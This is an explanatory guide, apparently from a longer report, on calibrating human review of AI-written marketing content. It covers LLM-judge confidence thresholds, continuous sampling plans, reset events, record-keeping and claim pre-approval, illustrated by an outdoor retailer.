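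The company may also leave out losses that fall on other people. Lijo reanalyses an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task the researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly. The consultants finished 7 to 12 minutes sooner than colleagues without AI but gave more wrong answers. By Lijo's calculation, using the AI was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes. In ordinary work, a consultant who counted only the time saved would leave out the loss to the client who received the wrong answer.

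Suppose a fault costs the retailer $50 and its customers $600. The retailer would skip the review if it counted only its own loss, but would review every item if it also counted its customers' losses. The rule should include everyone's losses, but the team that pays for the reviews has an incentive to leave some out, so the person outside the team who checks the harm ratings should also check the loss estimates.

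Finally, the rule treats items as separate, although one fault may appear in thousands of them. Suppose a template used for 5,000 product pages has a 1.16 percent chance of containing a fault that would cost the retailer $1 per page. Reviewing the pages one by one would save less than a cent per page. Reviewing the template once would save about $40 on average, ten times the cost of the review, because one correction fixes every page. The retailer should therefore apply the rule to the possible source of a fault, such as a template, a prompt or a supplier's data sheet.

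Copying also makes the same average fault rate more dangerous. With independent faults at 1.16 percent, about 58 of the 5,000 pages would be wrong. If the pages share a template, usually none would be wrong, but in about one batch in 86 they all would be. The retailer's staff can deal with 58 complaints, but 5,000 at once could overwhelm them, so the loss may be far more than 5,000 times the loss from one page. The retailer should estimate the loss from a fault in the whole group and include pages from every template in its sample. When a reviewer finds a fault, someone should look for copies of it and correct the source before the pipeline writes another batch.

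## Sending doubtful items to a person and adjusting review over time

The cost rule gives one answer for a whole group of items. In a group released after only automated checks, some items are still much more likely than the rest to be wrong, or would do more damage if they were, and the company can send those to a person. It can select them by their content or by the checker's low confidence. Content rules are necessary even with a good checker, because it can be wrong about an allergy claim with high confidence.

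### Escalating by content

A content rule sends an item to a person because of a claim in it or a change behind it, whatever verdict the checker gives. The retailer could start with three:

| Trigger | How the software recognises it | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| A health or safety claim | A word list ("nut free", "hypoallergenic") and an LLM judge for other wordings | Compares the claim with the supplier's full statement or a laboratory report |
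| A new supplier | The log contains no approved items from that supplier | Checks the data sheet, then the first descriptions that use it |
| A changed figure | A fixed rule compares every number with the last published version | Finds out why the figure changed and where else the old one appears |

The rule for changed figures catches errors that a database lookup cannot. Suppose a supplier updates its data sheet and accidentally changes a fabric weight from 120 to 210 grams per square metre. The new description matches the record, so it passes the lookup. A comparison with last month's page shows a 75 percent increase, and a person can ask the supplier about it.

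Each of these rules is an automated checker with its own miss rate. A word list that includes "nut free" will miss "a safe treat for allergy sufferers", so the retailer should include phrases like this in test items and count how many of those items reach a person.

Broad rules send more items to reviewers. In its training material on multi-agent systems, Microsoft warns that too many escalations overwhelm reviewers and too few let costly errors through. It recommends deciding what to escalate by combining the model's confidence with the financial impact, any breach of policy and any ambiguity in the request. The retailer can estimate reviewers' workload before launch by running its rules on last month's content.

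### Escalating by confidence

When no content rule applies, the company can let an LLM judge decide the items it is confident about and give the rest to a person. The company then has to choose how much confidence is enough. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a procedure that sets this threshold from human verdicts. In the paper's tests, a judge read two texts, such as two summaries of the same post, and predicted which one people preferred.

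The procedure starts with a confidence score for each verdict. The obvious choices are the probability the model assigns to its verdict and the confidence it states when asked. Both were far too high. When GPT-4 Turbo judged summaries, both scores differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by about 19 percentage points on average.

Jung and colleagues therefore used "simulated annotators". They showed the judge five examples of one person's choices and had it predict that person's verdict on a new pair. They repeated this with examples from four other people and averaged the five predictions, so confidence is low when the simulated people disagree. The average gap fell to about 4 points. Imitating real people explains only part of the improvement, because the gap fell to about 8 points even when the researchers assigned the example verdicts at random. A company may not need five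 simulations. On chatbot answers, the judges could decide 63.2 percent of cases with five simulated annotators and 60.9 percent with one, which cost less than a quarter as much.

Next, people label a calibration set, a random sample of the kind of items the judge will see. For each possible threshold, the company counts the calibration items with at least that much confidence (n) and the items among them on which the judge and the people disagreed (k). The observed rate, k/n, may be low by luck, so the company calculates an upper bound. This is the largest true disagreement rate R that satisfies:

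probability of k or fewer disagreements in n items, if the true rate is R ≥ 10%

If the true rate were above this bound, the company would see a result this good less than 10 percent of the time, so it can be 90 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than the bound.

If the judge disagrees with people at a rate R, the probability of seeing no disagreements in 45 cases is (1 − R)⁴⁵. At R = 5 percent, this is 9.9 percent, which is below the 10 percent cutoff, so 45 cases without a disagreement support the claim that the judge disagrees with people at most 5 percent of the time. With 44 cases, the probability is 10.5 percent, slightly too high to support the claim.

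Finally, the company starts at a high threshold and lowers it until the bound exceeds the target. The last threshold that passes is the one to use. Suppose the retailer's editors reject about a quarter of its advert headlines as exaggerated, and it wants a judge to take over some of this work with at most 5 percent disagreement. The editors label 200 headlines:

| Confidence threshold | Headlines at or above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
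|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 45 | 0 | 0% | 5.0% |
| 0.95 | 80 | 1 | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| 0.90 | 120 | 2 | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| 0.80 | 150 | 5 | 3.3% | 6.1% |

The observed rate at 0.80 is under 5 percent, but the upper bound is not, so the retailer uses 0.90. The judge then decides about 60 percent of the headlines and the editors read the rest. The search has to begin at a threshold with at least 45 headlines above it, because a threshold with fewer can't pass even if the judge and the editors agree on all of them.

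A company can also put a stronger judge between the cheap judge and the person. Jung and colleagues used three models in order of price, each deciding only the cases that the cheaper ones were unsure about. Each model needs its own threshold, set on the calibration items that the earlier models left undecided. To keep the overall confidence at 90 percent, the bound for each of the three models must hold with about 97 percent confidence.

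### How well the thresholds worked

In the summarisation test, Jung and colleagues set a target of 90 percent agreement with people and used 500 calibration items. They ran the test 1,000 times, each time with a new random split of the data. The three judges decided 55.7 percent of the cases on average and met the target in 90.8 percent of the runs, about as often as the method is designed to. When GPT-4 Turbo decided every case, it never met the target. When the researchers set GPT-4 Turbo's threshold from the observed disagreement rate, without the upper bound, it decided 57.7 percent of the cases but met the target in only 47.5 percent of the runs.

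The models in this 2024 test are now old, and current judges can probably decide more cases at the same target. But the guarantee required a lot of human review. If a judge left 44.3 percent of the retailer's 1,000 descriptions undecided, people would have to review 443 of them, compared with the 135 that the checker flagged in the earlier example.

People also find these cases harder. On chatbot answers, an average of 90.2 percent of the human annotators sided with the majority on cases the judges decided, but only 81.5 percent did on undecided cases. A company should therefore measure its reviewers' miss rate on escalated items, where it may be higher than usual. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* similarly bounds the error rate among decided cases. But its tests exclude the cases that the judge flags for human review, so they can't show how accurate the judge and the reviewers would be together.

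The method did not always reach the promised level of agreement. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, applied it to four datasets with a target of 85 percent agreement. With simulated annotators, one set of three newer open models met the target in about 90 percent of runs on two datasets. It met the target in 73.6 percent of runs on summaries and in only 46.9 percent on HH-RLHF, a collection of paired answers that people rated for helpfulness and harmlessness.

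Jin and colleagues blame the confidence scores, because higher confidence did not always mean more agreement with people. To fix this, they trained a small neural network to rank verdicts people agreed with above verdicts they disagreed with. This raised the success rates to 79.2 percent on summaries and 51.6 percent on HH-RLHF, still well short of 90 percent. It also needed about 3,000 extra examples for each dataset, which is a lot of labelling for a retailer.

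Poor ranking may not explain the whole shortfall. The procedure tests the thresholds in order and stops at the first failure, so its guarantee holds however badly the scores rank the items. Bad scores should mainly reduce the number of cases a judge can decide. Some runs could also have missed the target by chance, because each run measured agreement on a limited number of new cases. Whatever the cause, the retailer should test its chosen threshold on a second labelled sample before relying on it.

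### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee concerns agreement with people, who may be wrong or may be answering a different question. In one of Jung and colleagues' examples, an answer to the question of who Nikola Tesla was calls him "she". All the annotators and the judge preferred it to a four-word alternative. It may well have been the better answer, but the error makes it unfit to publish.

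Agreement is also a poor target when faults are rare, because a judge can agree with reviewers on most items by passing everything. For descriptions, the retailer should look only at the items that the judge confidently passed, count the faulty ones, and use the harm rating to set a limit on their share. To show with 90 percent confidence that this share is below 1 percent, the retailer needs to check 230 of these items and find no faults. At 95 percent confidence, the 3/n rule gives 300.

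An average can hide poor results in one category. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that AI systems can fail on particular subgroups and types of input. The retailer's judge could meet its target on jackets and tents but still be unreliable on food.

Labelling hundreds of items in every category would be expensive, so Zhou and colleagues offer a quicker way, based on betting, to look for a category where the judge does badly. Suppose the retailer requires the judge to be right 95 percent of the time in every category of reasonable size. A tester starts with an imaginary dollar, picks a suspicious category, and bets that the judge is right only 75 percent of the time there. An expert then labels items drawn at random from that category. Each wrong verdict by the judge multiplies the stake by 5 (0.25/0.05), and each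 right one by 0.79 (0.75/0.95).

If every category meets the requirement, the stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. Three wrong verdicts among the first ten glove descriptions bring it to about $24, which is good evidence that some category falls short. The 5 percent limit holds even if the tester switches categories after any result and stops at any time, which would invalidate an ordinary significance test. Failing to find a bad category is much weaker evidence that every category meets the requirement, since the tester may have checked the wrong ones.

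A threshold also doesn't catch errors made with high confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests the decision model Jev, uses the same arrangement of accepting confident verdicts and escalating the others to a stronger LLM judge. On prose with no reference text, every LLM judge in the study did little better than chance but still gave confident verdicts. Escalation can't help there because few verdicts fall below the threshold, and a stronger judge may make the same error. The retailer should give the judge the data sheet and keep sampling items that the judge passed with high confidence.

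Finally, the calculation assumes that new items resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested one violation of this assumption by calibrating on chatbot answers from some models and judging answers from others. They still met each target in more than 90 percent of the runs, although at a target of 90 percent agreement the judges decided only 31.8 percent of cases. This is encouraging for a retailer that changes its writing model, but it is little evidence for one that starts selling climbing harnesses, whose descriptions contain claims absent from the calibration set.

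### Adjusting review after launch

A threshold from last spring's labels can't respond to a pipeline that gets worse in autumn. Factories had this problem long before AI. In 1943 Harold Dodge, one of the founders of statistical quality control, published a plan for goods that come off a production belt one after another, as *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes. It has two phases:

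1. A person reviews every item until i items in a row are free of faults.
2. The person then reviews only a random fraction f of the items. As soon as one of them is faulty, full review starts again.

Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the long-run share of items that a person reviews when a share p is faulty:

share reviewed = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

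Suppose the retailer applies the plan to descriptions that have passed its automated checks, with i = 50 and f = 10 percent. If 1 percent of them are faulty, each period of full review lasts 65 items on average and each period of sampling lasts 1,000. The reviewer reads all 65 and about 100 of the 1,000, or 16 percent of the total. If 5 percent are faulty, full review lasts about 240 items and sampling 200, so the reviewer reads 59 percent of the total.

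| Fault rate before review | Share reviewed | Fault rate after review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 59% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% |

The fault rate after review is highest, at about 2.2 percent, when roughly 4 percent of items are faulty before review. Above 4 percent, the plan requires full review so often that fewer faults get out. The plan therefore limits the retailer's long-run fault rate even if the retailer doesn't know how good its pipeline is. If 2.2 percent is too high, the retailer can raise i or f.

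The ceiling depends on two assumptions. One is that each item has the same chance of being faulty, independently of the others, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959) call statistical control. Without it, the worst possible long-run rate under these settings is 15 percent. This would happen if the pipeline produced only sound items during full review and only faulty ones during sampling. The reviewer would catch the tenth faulty item on average, so nine faults would go out in every 60 items. Hryniewicz cites a description of this case as the work of an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector. Even without such an adversary, a bad template can produce a long run of faults just after the reviewer has switched to sampling, so the real ceiling may be well above 2.2 percent.

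The other assumption is that the reviewer catches every fault. If the reviewer catches only 70 percent, clean runs of 50 become easier to reach. At a 5 percent fault rate, the share reviewed falls from 59 to 40 percent and the fault rate after review rises from 2.0 to 3.6 percent. The continuous sampling standard from the standards organisation ASTM (2021) includes a safeguard called checking inspection. During full review, someone re-examines a sample of the items reviewers have already checked, at rate f or higher. Seeded errors would serve the same purpose.

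Even under ideal conditions, sampling detects problems slowly. At f = 10 percent, the reviewer sees one faulty item in ten, so an average of nine go out before the sample catches one. This average is the same at any fault rate, but the nine go out within about 33 items if 30 percent of items suddenly become faulty, and within about 200 if 5 percent do. A company that can't accept nine such faults needs a higher f, such as 50 percent, at which an average of one goes out before the sample catches one.

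Dodge's original plan is also abrupt. One fault in the sample brings back full review, and Hryniewicz considers the frequent switching its weakest point. Later versions are gentler:

- In CSP-2, the reviewer keeps sampling after one fault and returns to full review only if another turns up soon afterwards, usually within i items.
- CSP-3 adds a check of the next four items after the first fault, as protection against a sudden decline.
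- Multi-level plans lower the sampling rate in steps while the results stay good.
- In CSP-5, the reviewer takes one item at random from each group of ten (at f = 10 percent). If it is faulty, the reviewer checks the other nine before returning to full review.

CSP-5 suits pages that the retailer can hold until the whole group clears, while CSP-2 suits low-harm content, where an isolated fault shouldn't trigger 50 more reviews.

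Whichever version the retailer uses, it should run the plan separately for each supplier or template. A new glove supplier then starts in full review, as the content rule requires, without changing how tent content is reviewed. The retailer also has to prepare for the extra work, because the plan requires the most review when quality is worst. If the reviewers can't keep up, the pipeline has to slow down, since full review loses its benefit if they skim.

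Dodge's plan ignores the checker's confidence. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. A person reviews every item below a confidence threshold and spot-checks a random share of the rest, and the threshold moves whenever the person finds a fault. Suppose the retailer wants no more than 20 percent of faults to escape review, spot-checks 10 percent of the confident items, and uses a fairly small step size of 0.02 to adjust the threshold. A fault found in a spot check raises the threshold by 0.14, because there are probably several more among the items nobody checked. A fault found in an item below the threshold lowers the threshold by only 0.004.

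The method needs no assumption about how faults arise, so it can still work when templates are bad or models change. But with these settings, the expected share of faults that escape review may differ from the target by up to 60 divided by the expected number of faults. Keeping that difference within 10 percentage points takes 600 faults, or 12,000 descriptions at a 5 percent fault rate. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak when errors are rare, and they too assume that the reviewer always catches the error. A retailer with a few hundred descriptions a month is better off with Dodge's plan.

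### Events that reset trust

Fifty clean items show only how the pipeline worked when it wrote them, so if a change could affect the fault rate or the checker's miss rate, the company should return to full review without waiting for a fault.

| Event | What may have changed | What to do besides full review |
|---|---|---|
| New writing model | The kinds of fault, and how easily the checker spots them | Label a fresh sample and compare the checker's miss rates |
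| New checker model | The meaning of its confidence scores | Rerun the test set and set the threshold again |
| New prompt or template | Every item that uses it | Review the template and a few varied outputs before release |
| New supplier or data source | The accuracy of the facts | Compare a sample of the records with the products or original documents |
| New market or language | The claims, the law and the readers | Put the questions to counsel again and label items from that market |

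A new market needs its own calibration set even if the products are the same. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that a simple correction could align LLM judges' scores with human scores in retail conversations. It still recommends setting the correction separately for each subject area and measure, and having people validate the safety measures, on which LLM judges and people differed most.

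Resetting the review plans after every small edit would discourage the team from improving its prompts. At a 1 percent fault rate, each reset requires about 65 reviews for every supplier or template with its own plan. The team can reset less often by collecting edits into one weekly release. It should also regularly rerun a fixed set of test items, since a provider may update a model without renaming it.

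### Records to keep

The legal record of a review shows what the reviewer approved. To adjust the amount of review and find related faults later, the company also needs to store, for every item:

- the versions of the models, prompts and template
- the source records the agents used, with their dates
- the checker's verdict and confidence, and the threshold in force
- the reason a person saw the item (a content rule, low confidence, full review or the random sample)
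- the chance that the item had of being reviewed
- the reviewer's decision, the reason for it and the time
- every place where the company published the item

Microsoft recommends recording the time, rationale and outcome of every approval, and using the reasons for rejections to find an agent's systematic errors.

Estimates of the fault rate need to account for each item's chance of review, because reviewers see doubtful items more often than others. Suppose the retailer publishes 1,000 descriptions in a month. Reviewers read all 300 escalated ones and find 12 faults, then read 70 of the other 700 and find one. Because those 70 are a 10 percent sample, the one fault represents about ten among the 700, which gives an estimate of 22 faults in 1,000, or 2.2 percent. This estimate is rough, because one more fault in the sample would raise it to 3.2 percent. Dividing all 13 faults by all 370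 reviews would give 3.5 percent, because that calculation gives the escalated items too much weight.

### Stopping and withdrawing a batch

When a reviewer finds a serious fault, someone has to stop publication from the suspected source first and leave correcting the item until last, because the pipeline may be producing more items like it. The retailer should name a person on every shift who can stop publication without asking a manager. The software should also stop publication automatically after certain events, such as the discovery of a false safety claim in the random sample.

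Suppose a reviewer finds the wrong washing temperature on a jacket page and traces it to the template. The retailer should use the version numbers in the log to find the last change to the template or its data, and include every page since then in the suspect batch. Starting from the last clean page in the sample could miss faulty pages, because that page may come from after the template went wrong. If the fault affects 30 percent of the template's pages, there is still a 34 percent chance that three sampled pages in a row will be clean.

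The retailer then takes those pages down or restores the previous version, if that version is sound. It needs the log of where each item went, because marketplaces and printed catalogues may still carry the old text. For emails and other content that it can't recall, it has to send a correction to the same recipients. If customers could have acted on a harmful claim, the retailer should contact them before it finishes investigating the cause.

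Once the team has corrected the source, it puts the new versions through full review and restarts the plan from the beginning for that template. The team should also add the fault to the test set and find out why the checker passed it.

The retailer should practise these steps with a harmless test batch and time each one. The earlier decision to publish some high-harm content with only automated checks was based on the assumption that the retailer could withdraw a faulty item before anyone acted on it. If the drill takes two days and people use the content within hours, that assumption is wrong, and a person has to review the content before it is published.

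## Applying the method to marketing content

This table shows the whole decision for each kind of marketing content, from the harm rating to the level of review. The outdoor retailer's pipeline writes the first five kinds. The retailer sells no investments, so the last row is for a US broker-dealer with a similar pipeline.

| Content | Harm | Legal duty | Usable automated checks | Level of review |
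|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | Low | Liability if misleading | Lookup of product name and colour; LLM judge that sees the picture | Automated checks, with a small random sample after publication |
| Plain product descriptions | Low to medium | Liability if false | Lookup of specifications; LLM judge with the data sheet | Automated checks and a random sample; every item for suppliers with poor data |
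| Price and promotion messages | Medium | Liability if misleading | Fixed rule that compares price, dates and exclusions with the shop's system | A person approves each promotion once and samples emails before they go out |
| Comparative claims | High | Liability if false or without evidence | Exact match with an approved claim; expiry date | A person reviews every new text |
| Health or sustainability claims | High | Liability, and in the EU possibly a label or human review | Exact match with an approved claim; fixed rule for required warnings | A person reviews every new text |
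| Investment adverts | High | A registered principal must approve retail communications | Fixed rules for missing disclosures; LLM judge to assist the principal | The principal approves every retail communication outside the exceptions |

The most serious claim in a text determines its level of review, so a person has to review an otherwise plain description that says "made from recycled polyester".

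Under the cost rule, most plain descriptions don't justify full human review, because a typical fault costs the retailer a $50 refund and reviewing every description pays for itself only when a fault costs at least $494. That threshold depends on the retailer's own fault rate, and published rates are a poor substitute. In *Attribute-Aware Controlled Product Generation with LLMs for E-commerce* (2026), experts checked 2,000 synthetic products written by a language model and found that 99.6 percent read naturally but 3.5 percent lacked valid attribute values. Fluent text is therefore weak evidence of accurate text.

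A mistake in a promotion, like one in a template, appears in every copy, so reading the promotion carefully once achieves more than skimming hundreds of emails.

### The two hardest kinds of claim

Suppose an agent writes that the rain jacket is "lighter than any other waterproof jacket". If this is false, the retailer may have to pay refunds, answer a competitor's complaint and withdraw the campaign. It can recover from that, so the claim's rating starts at medium. The rating rises to high because more than 1,000 people may act on the claim, the error could last for months, and shoppers don't know what every rival jacket weighs.

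Automated checks can't easily replace the person here. The retailer's records contain the weight of its own jacket but not of competitors' jackets, so two LLM judges that read those records would both lack the competitors' weights. An agent could search the web for lighter jackets, but finding none wouldn't prove that none exist. The claim can also become false later if a competitor launches a lighter jacket. A reviewer therefore has to see the dated comparison behind the claim, and someone has to repeat the comparison before the claim expires.

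The retailer can avoid most of this work by narrowing the claim. "30 grams lighter than our 2025 model" compares two weights the retailer already has, so a database lookup can check it, and no competitor can make it false.

The first difficulty with health and sustainability claims is recognising them. In a trial described in its *Pulse Report* (2025), the UK's advertising regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), used a language model to screen alcohol adverts. The model flagged "Gentle on the Waistline" as an implied claim about weight control, which the rules prohibit for alcoholic drinks, and the ASA's experts agreed. A word list would probably have missed it. The retailer's equivalent might be "kind to rivers" in a description of a jacket's waterproof coating.

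An advert can also break the rules by leaving something out. About 48 percent of the adverts for alcohol-free drinks in the trial had potential problems, almost always because they did not state the alcohol content clearly. A fixed rule can check whether a required figure or warning appears, but a person may need to judge whether it is prominent enough.

"Made from recycled polyester" gets a high rating for much the same reasons as the comparison. The likely loss is recoverable, but many people rely on the claim, few would test the fabric, and nobody can tell recycled polyester from new by looking. The reviewer should check the claim against the fibre certificate. If the retailer also wants to avoid the EU label, the reviewer has to examine the substance of the whole text, not just those four words.

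### Approving claims in advance

The retailer can reduce this work by having lawyers approve a list of claims that agents may use. Each entry needs the exact wording, the product, the evidence and its date, the countries and languages covered, any qualifier that must appear, an expiry date and the approver's name. The pipeline then works in four steps:

1. Product staff propose a claim and attach the evidence, and a lawyer approves or rewrites it.
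2. The writing agent selects the claim by its number, and software inserts the approved words.
3. After the last edit, a fixed rule checks that the words still match, that the entry covers this product and country, and that it hasn't expired.
4. Another checker looks for factual claims in the text that the agent wrote itself and sends any it finds to a person.

The third step is simple and reliable. The fourth has a miss rate that the retailer must measure, because an agent restricted to selecting approved claims can still add a new one in the sentence around them.

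| Fault | Does the list stop it? | What else could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent shortens "the outer fabric is 60 percent recycled polyester" to "recycled polyester" | Yes, if the match follows the last edit | Not needed |
| An agent uses a claim approved for another jacket | Yes, if the rule compares product codes | Not needed |
| The supplier's certificate is wrong | No | A laboratory test |
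| The agent's own sentence implies a new claim | Only if the checker notices it | A person or a second judge |
| A true claim appears in a misleading setting | No | A person who sees the whole page |
| An offer contradicts the shop | No | A test purchase |

For example, the approved claim "keeps out light rain" is misleading beneath a photograph of a climber in a storm. The words match the list, but the page suggests a much tougher jacket. A reviewer who receives only the text can't see this, so the review screen must show the finished page, including its picture and headline.

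An offer can become wrong after the lawyer approves its wording, because the shop can change. An email may repeat the approved text, "20 percent off all jackets until Sunday", although the shop's software excludes the new rain jacket. Before sending the email, the pipeline should put each advertised jacket in a test basket, apply the discount and compare the total with the offer. It should repeat the test if anyone changes the price or the terms.

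Like a template, the list concentrates the risk, and MarTech's *Risks of AI-generated creative* warns that an automated system can repeat one unsupported claim across thousands of texts. But concentration also makes careful approval practical. Lawyers who spend 20 minutes on each of 150 claims can review the list in 50 hours, while spending four minutes on each of 10,000 texts that use those claims would take about 667 hours.

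Approving the list alone doesn't replace human review of new texts that make high-harm claims. But once a person has approved a complete text, the retailer can publish copies of it for the same product until the evidence expires, as long as an automated check confirms that each copy is exact.

### Testing marketing text against written requirements

A list of approved claims can't cover every way an advert might break a rule. A broader checker compares the whole text with the company's requirements. Purpura, Chen and Shinde (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content*, tested such a checker at the US bank Capital One. One of their example requirements is that an advert for a deposit account must disclose the account's fees and the date any temporary fee waiver ends.

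The checker works in two stages. The first converts the draft and each of 460 requirements into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then keeps the 50 closest to the draft. This retained 89 percent of the relevant requirements on average and avoided 89 percent of the comparisons in the second stage. There, a small language model processes the draft with one requirement at a time and outputs its reasoning and a judgment on whether the draft violates the requirement.

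AI produced almost all the labels. For the first stage, a larger model labeled which requirements were relevant to 680 marketing emails. For the second, a model rewrote sound drafts to break a particular requirement while changing as little else as possible, then explained the violation and confirmed it. The model then repaired those drafts to make them compliant. The final test contained 2,162 violations and the same number of compliant counterparts.

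Purpura and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model write several answers to the same prompt, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The researchers based the scores on different combinations of the right format, the right verdict, and reasoning that shared wording with the reference explanation.

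The larger model trained with GRPO and rewarded for format and shared wording did best, judging 66.5 percent of the pairs correctly. The same model got 52.2 percent right after supervised fine-tuning with reasoning. Adding a reward for the right verdict lowered accuracy to 61.1 percent. Purpura and colleagues suspect that a full explanation teaches the model more than a single "true" or "false".

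The best model missed 26 percent of the violations. Half the pairs were violations and 64.4 percent of the model's flags were correct, so it also flagged about 41 percent of the compliant drafts. One of the smaller models missed only 8 percent of the violations but flagged about 92 percent of the compliant drafts, so it was hardly better than guessing.

The two stages together would miss more violations than the second stage alone. If the first stage drops 11 percent of the relevant requirements and the second misses 26 percent of the violations among the rest, about 34 percent of violations go undetected. False alarms also add up, because the second stage judges each requirement separately. A compliant email with ten relevant requirements would receive about four false flags, so almost every email would go to a person.

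These results rule out unattended use, and Purpura and colleagues intend the tool for use under human supervision. About 5.5 percent of the best model's answers did not follow the required format, and in their test they counted any answer the software could not read as "no violation". A company running a live pipeline should instead block the text from publication when the answer is unreadable.

The test is much weaker evidence about the limits of current technology, because its models were tiny by 2026 standards and a larger one might do far better. But even a better score would only show agreement with another model about artificial violations, so a company would still need real drafts labelled by its own lawyers. The models' written reasoning can't replace those labels, since *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025)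 found enough common errors in such explanations to classify them by type.

### How regulators and platforms combine screening with people

In ASA's alcohol trial, a model assessed nearly 6,000 real adverts using the alcohol rules, examples from past rulings and the principles that ASA's experts apply. Experts then reviewed every advert it flagged and a sample of those it passed. About 40 percent of the flagged adverts were possible breaches, and ASA estimates that the model caught about 65 percent of the problem adverts. It did well on definite rules and worse on those that require judgement about context.

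If 40 of every 1,000 adverts had problems, the model would flag 65 at those rates, 26 of them correctly. It would pass the remaining 935, of which 14, or about 1.5 percent, would have problems. That is a good result for a regulator that would otherwise rely on complaints, because experts would find 26 possible breaches by reading 65 adverts, but an advertiser is legally responsible for the 14 that the model missed.

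In a later project, ASA looked for people under 25 in alcohol and gambling adverts. Software flagged anyone who might be under 30, and experts then judged whether the person seemed to be under 25. According to ASA's *The Depiction of Under 25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* (2026), 1.7 percent of the 4,841 adverts with faces were clear breaches and 7.8 percent were possible ones. The five-year margin reduces misses but takes more expert time. ASA does not report how many young people the software took to be over 30. For its allergy claims, the retailer could similarly have software flag every mention of an ingredient and have a person decide which mentions matter.

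Google relies more heavily on automation. It blocked or removed 8.3 billion adverts in 2025, over 99 percent of them before anyone saw them, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. TechWyse's *Google’s 2025 Ads Safety Report* says that by the end of that year, Google reviewed most of its Responsive Search Ads instantly on submission. In *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*, Google says that it can quickly neutralise threats that slip through, and that this speed also helps its experts concentrate on complex work that needs human judgement.

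The 99 percent is a share of the adverts that Google stopped, so it leaves out every bad advert that Google never found and can't be read as a catch rate. According to the report, incorrect suspensions of advertisers also fell by 80 percent, but it doesn't give the number that remained. An advertiser shouldn't take a platform's approval as evidence that a claim is true, because the platform is enforcing its own policies and normally has no laboratory report to compare with the advert.

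### What advertisers and agencies do

Mondelez International, the maker of Oreo, describes dividing the work much as it is divided for high-harm claims. Michael Lampert, the company's head of generative AI, says in Beet.TV's *Gen AI Speeds Content Production for Our Brands* (2026) that AI-made content must pass about 16 compliance tests, on matters such as overconsumption and the depiction of people, before a person decides whether it goes live. Outside agencies do most of the work on the platform, and all users must first complete training. Retail Systems' *Mondelez to deploy Generative AI for ads as marketing costs fall* reports that another executive promised people would review all the content.

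Other advertisers keep AI further from the customer. Ally Bank uses it to speed up media buying and for behind-the-scenes content, but had not published any AI-made adverts when its marketing chief spoke to McCoy for *The AI paradox* (2026). The clothing retailer Duluth lets agents handle bidding and manage variations of its adverts, while people oversee its voice and humour. Practice also varies within Mondelez, whose Luna Bar brand uses agents only for brainstorming.

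The agency R/GA has moved from checking individual items towards testing the system. Its technology chief, Nick Coronges, says in Marketing Brew's *Breaking down how to be ‘better safe than sorry’ with agentic AI* that teams could once approve every line. Now they run the system repeatedly to see whether the results are right, as a game studio plays its own game. This makes sense when there are too many personalised adverts for anyone to read them all. But Coronges doesn't say how many runs are enough, and even 300 independent runs without a fault would only support the claim that the fault rate is below about 1 percent.

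These statements are evidence of what companies allow AI to do, but not of how well their checks work. Lampert says Mondelez piloted its platform in seven markets and knows it works as intended, but he gives no miss rate for the 16 tests or for the people who make the final decision.

Some vendors' statements offer even less. Ogilvy, an agency owned by the advertising group WPP, promotes a WPP platform that lets brands publish directly to the major advertising platforms while "ensuring global brand compliance", but the announcement doesn't explain how. The Media Leader writes that an agent from Epsilon, part of the rival group Publicis, could create personalised content and launch campaigns in real time. This describes a capability, not a campaign that ran safely without people. A buyer should ask such a vendor how often its checks miss each kind of fault and who labelled the test items.

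### Brand voice and taste

A wrong price is objectively an error, but experienced editors may disagree about whether a headline sounds like the brand. In *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which tests a system for writing personalised content, two people scored texts for brand consistency and for how well they met the request. Their agreement was no better than chance on either score, with a weighted kappa of 0, and a third person had to settle 129 major differences.

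Three evaluations by language models were much more consistent, with brand scores within one point of each other in 97.3 percent of cases. That consistency doesn't make them accurate, and only one of the four effects the study measured went in the same direction for the people and the models.

Like Shopify, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) treats agreement among people as the ceiling for an automated judge on subjective criteria. If the retailer's editors agree no more often than chance would predict, the retailer has no standard for measuring a judge, and a miss rate would be meaningless.

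Many people in advertising conclude that a person has to decide. Rob Reilly, WPP's global chief creative officer, tells Fortune (2026) that human creativity is "under fire". Sunny Bonnell, who runs the branding agency Motto, tells McCoy that automation cannot create trust and taste. Both sell creative work, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but it has some independent support. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compared how people and three language models ranked marketing ideas from various AI systems. With one set of instructions, the correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.60, and the study concludes that such judges are at most a coarse filter. Those three models are now old, and newer ones may agree more closely with people.

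MarTech adds that a brand's voice includes rhythm, humour and cultural awareness that a style guide doesn't capture. Texts that look acceptable alone may together make the brand sound inconsistent. Reviewing them one by one would not reveal that problem either, so an editor should regularly read a batch from every channel side by side.

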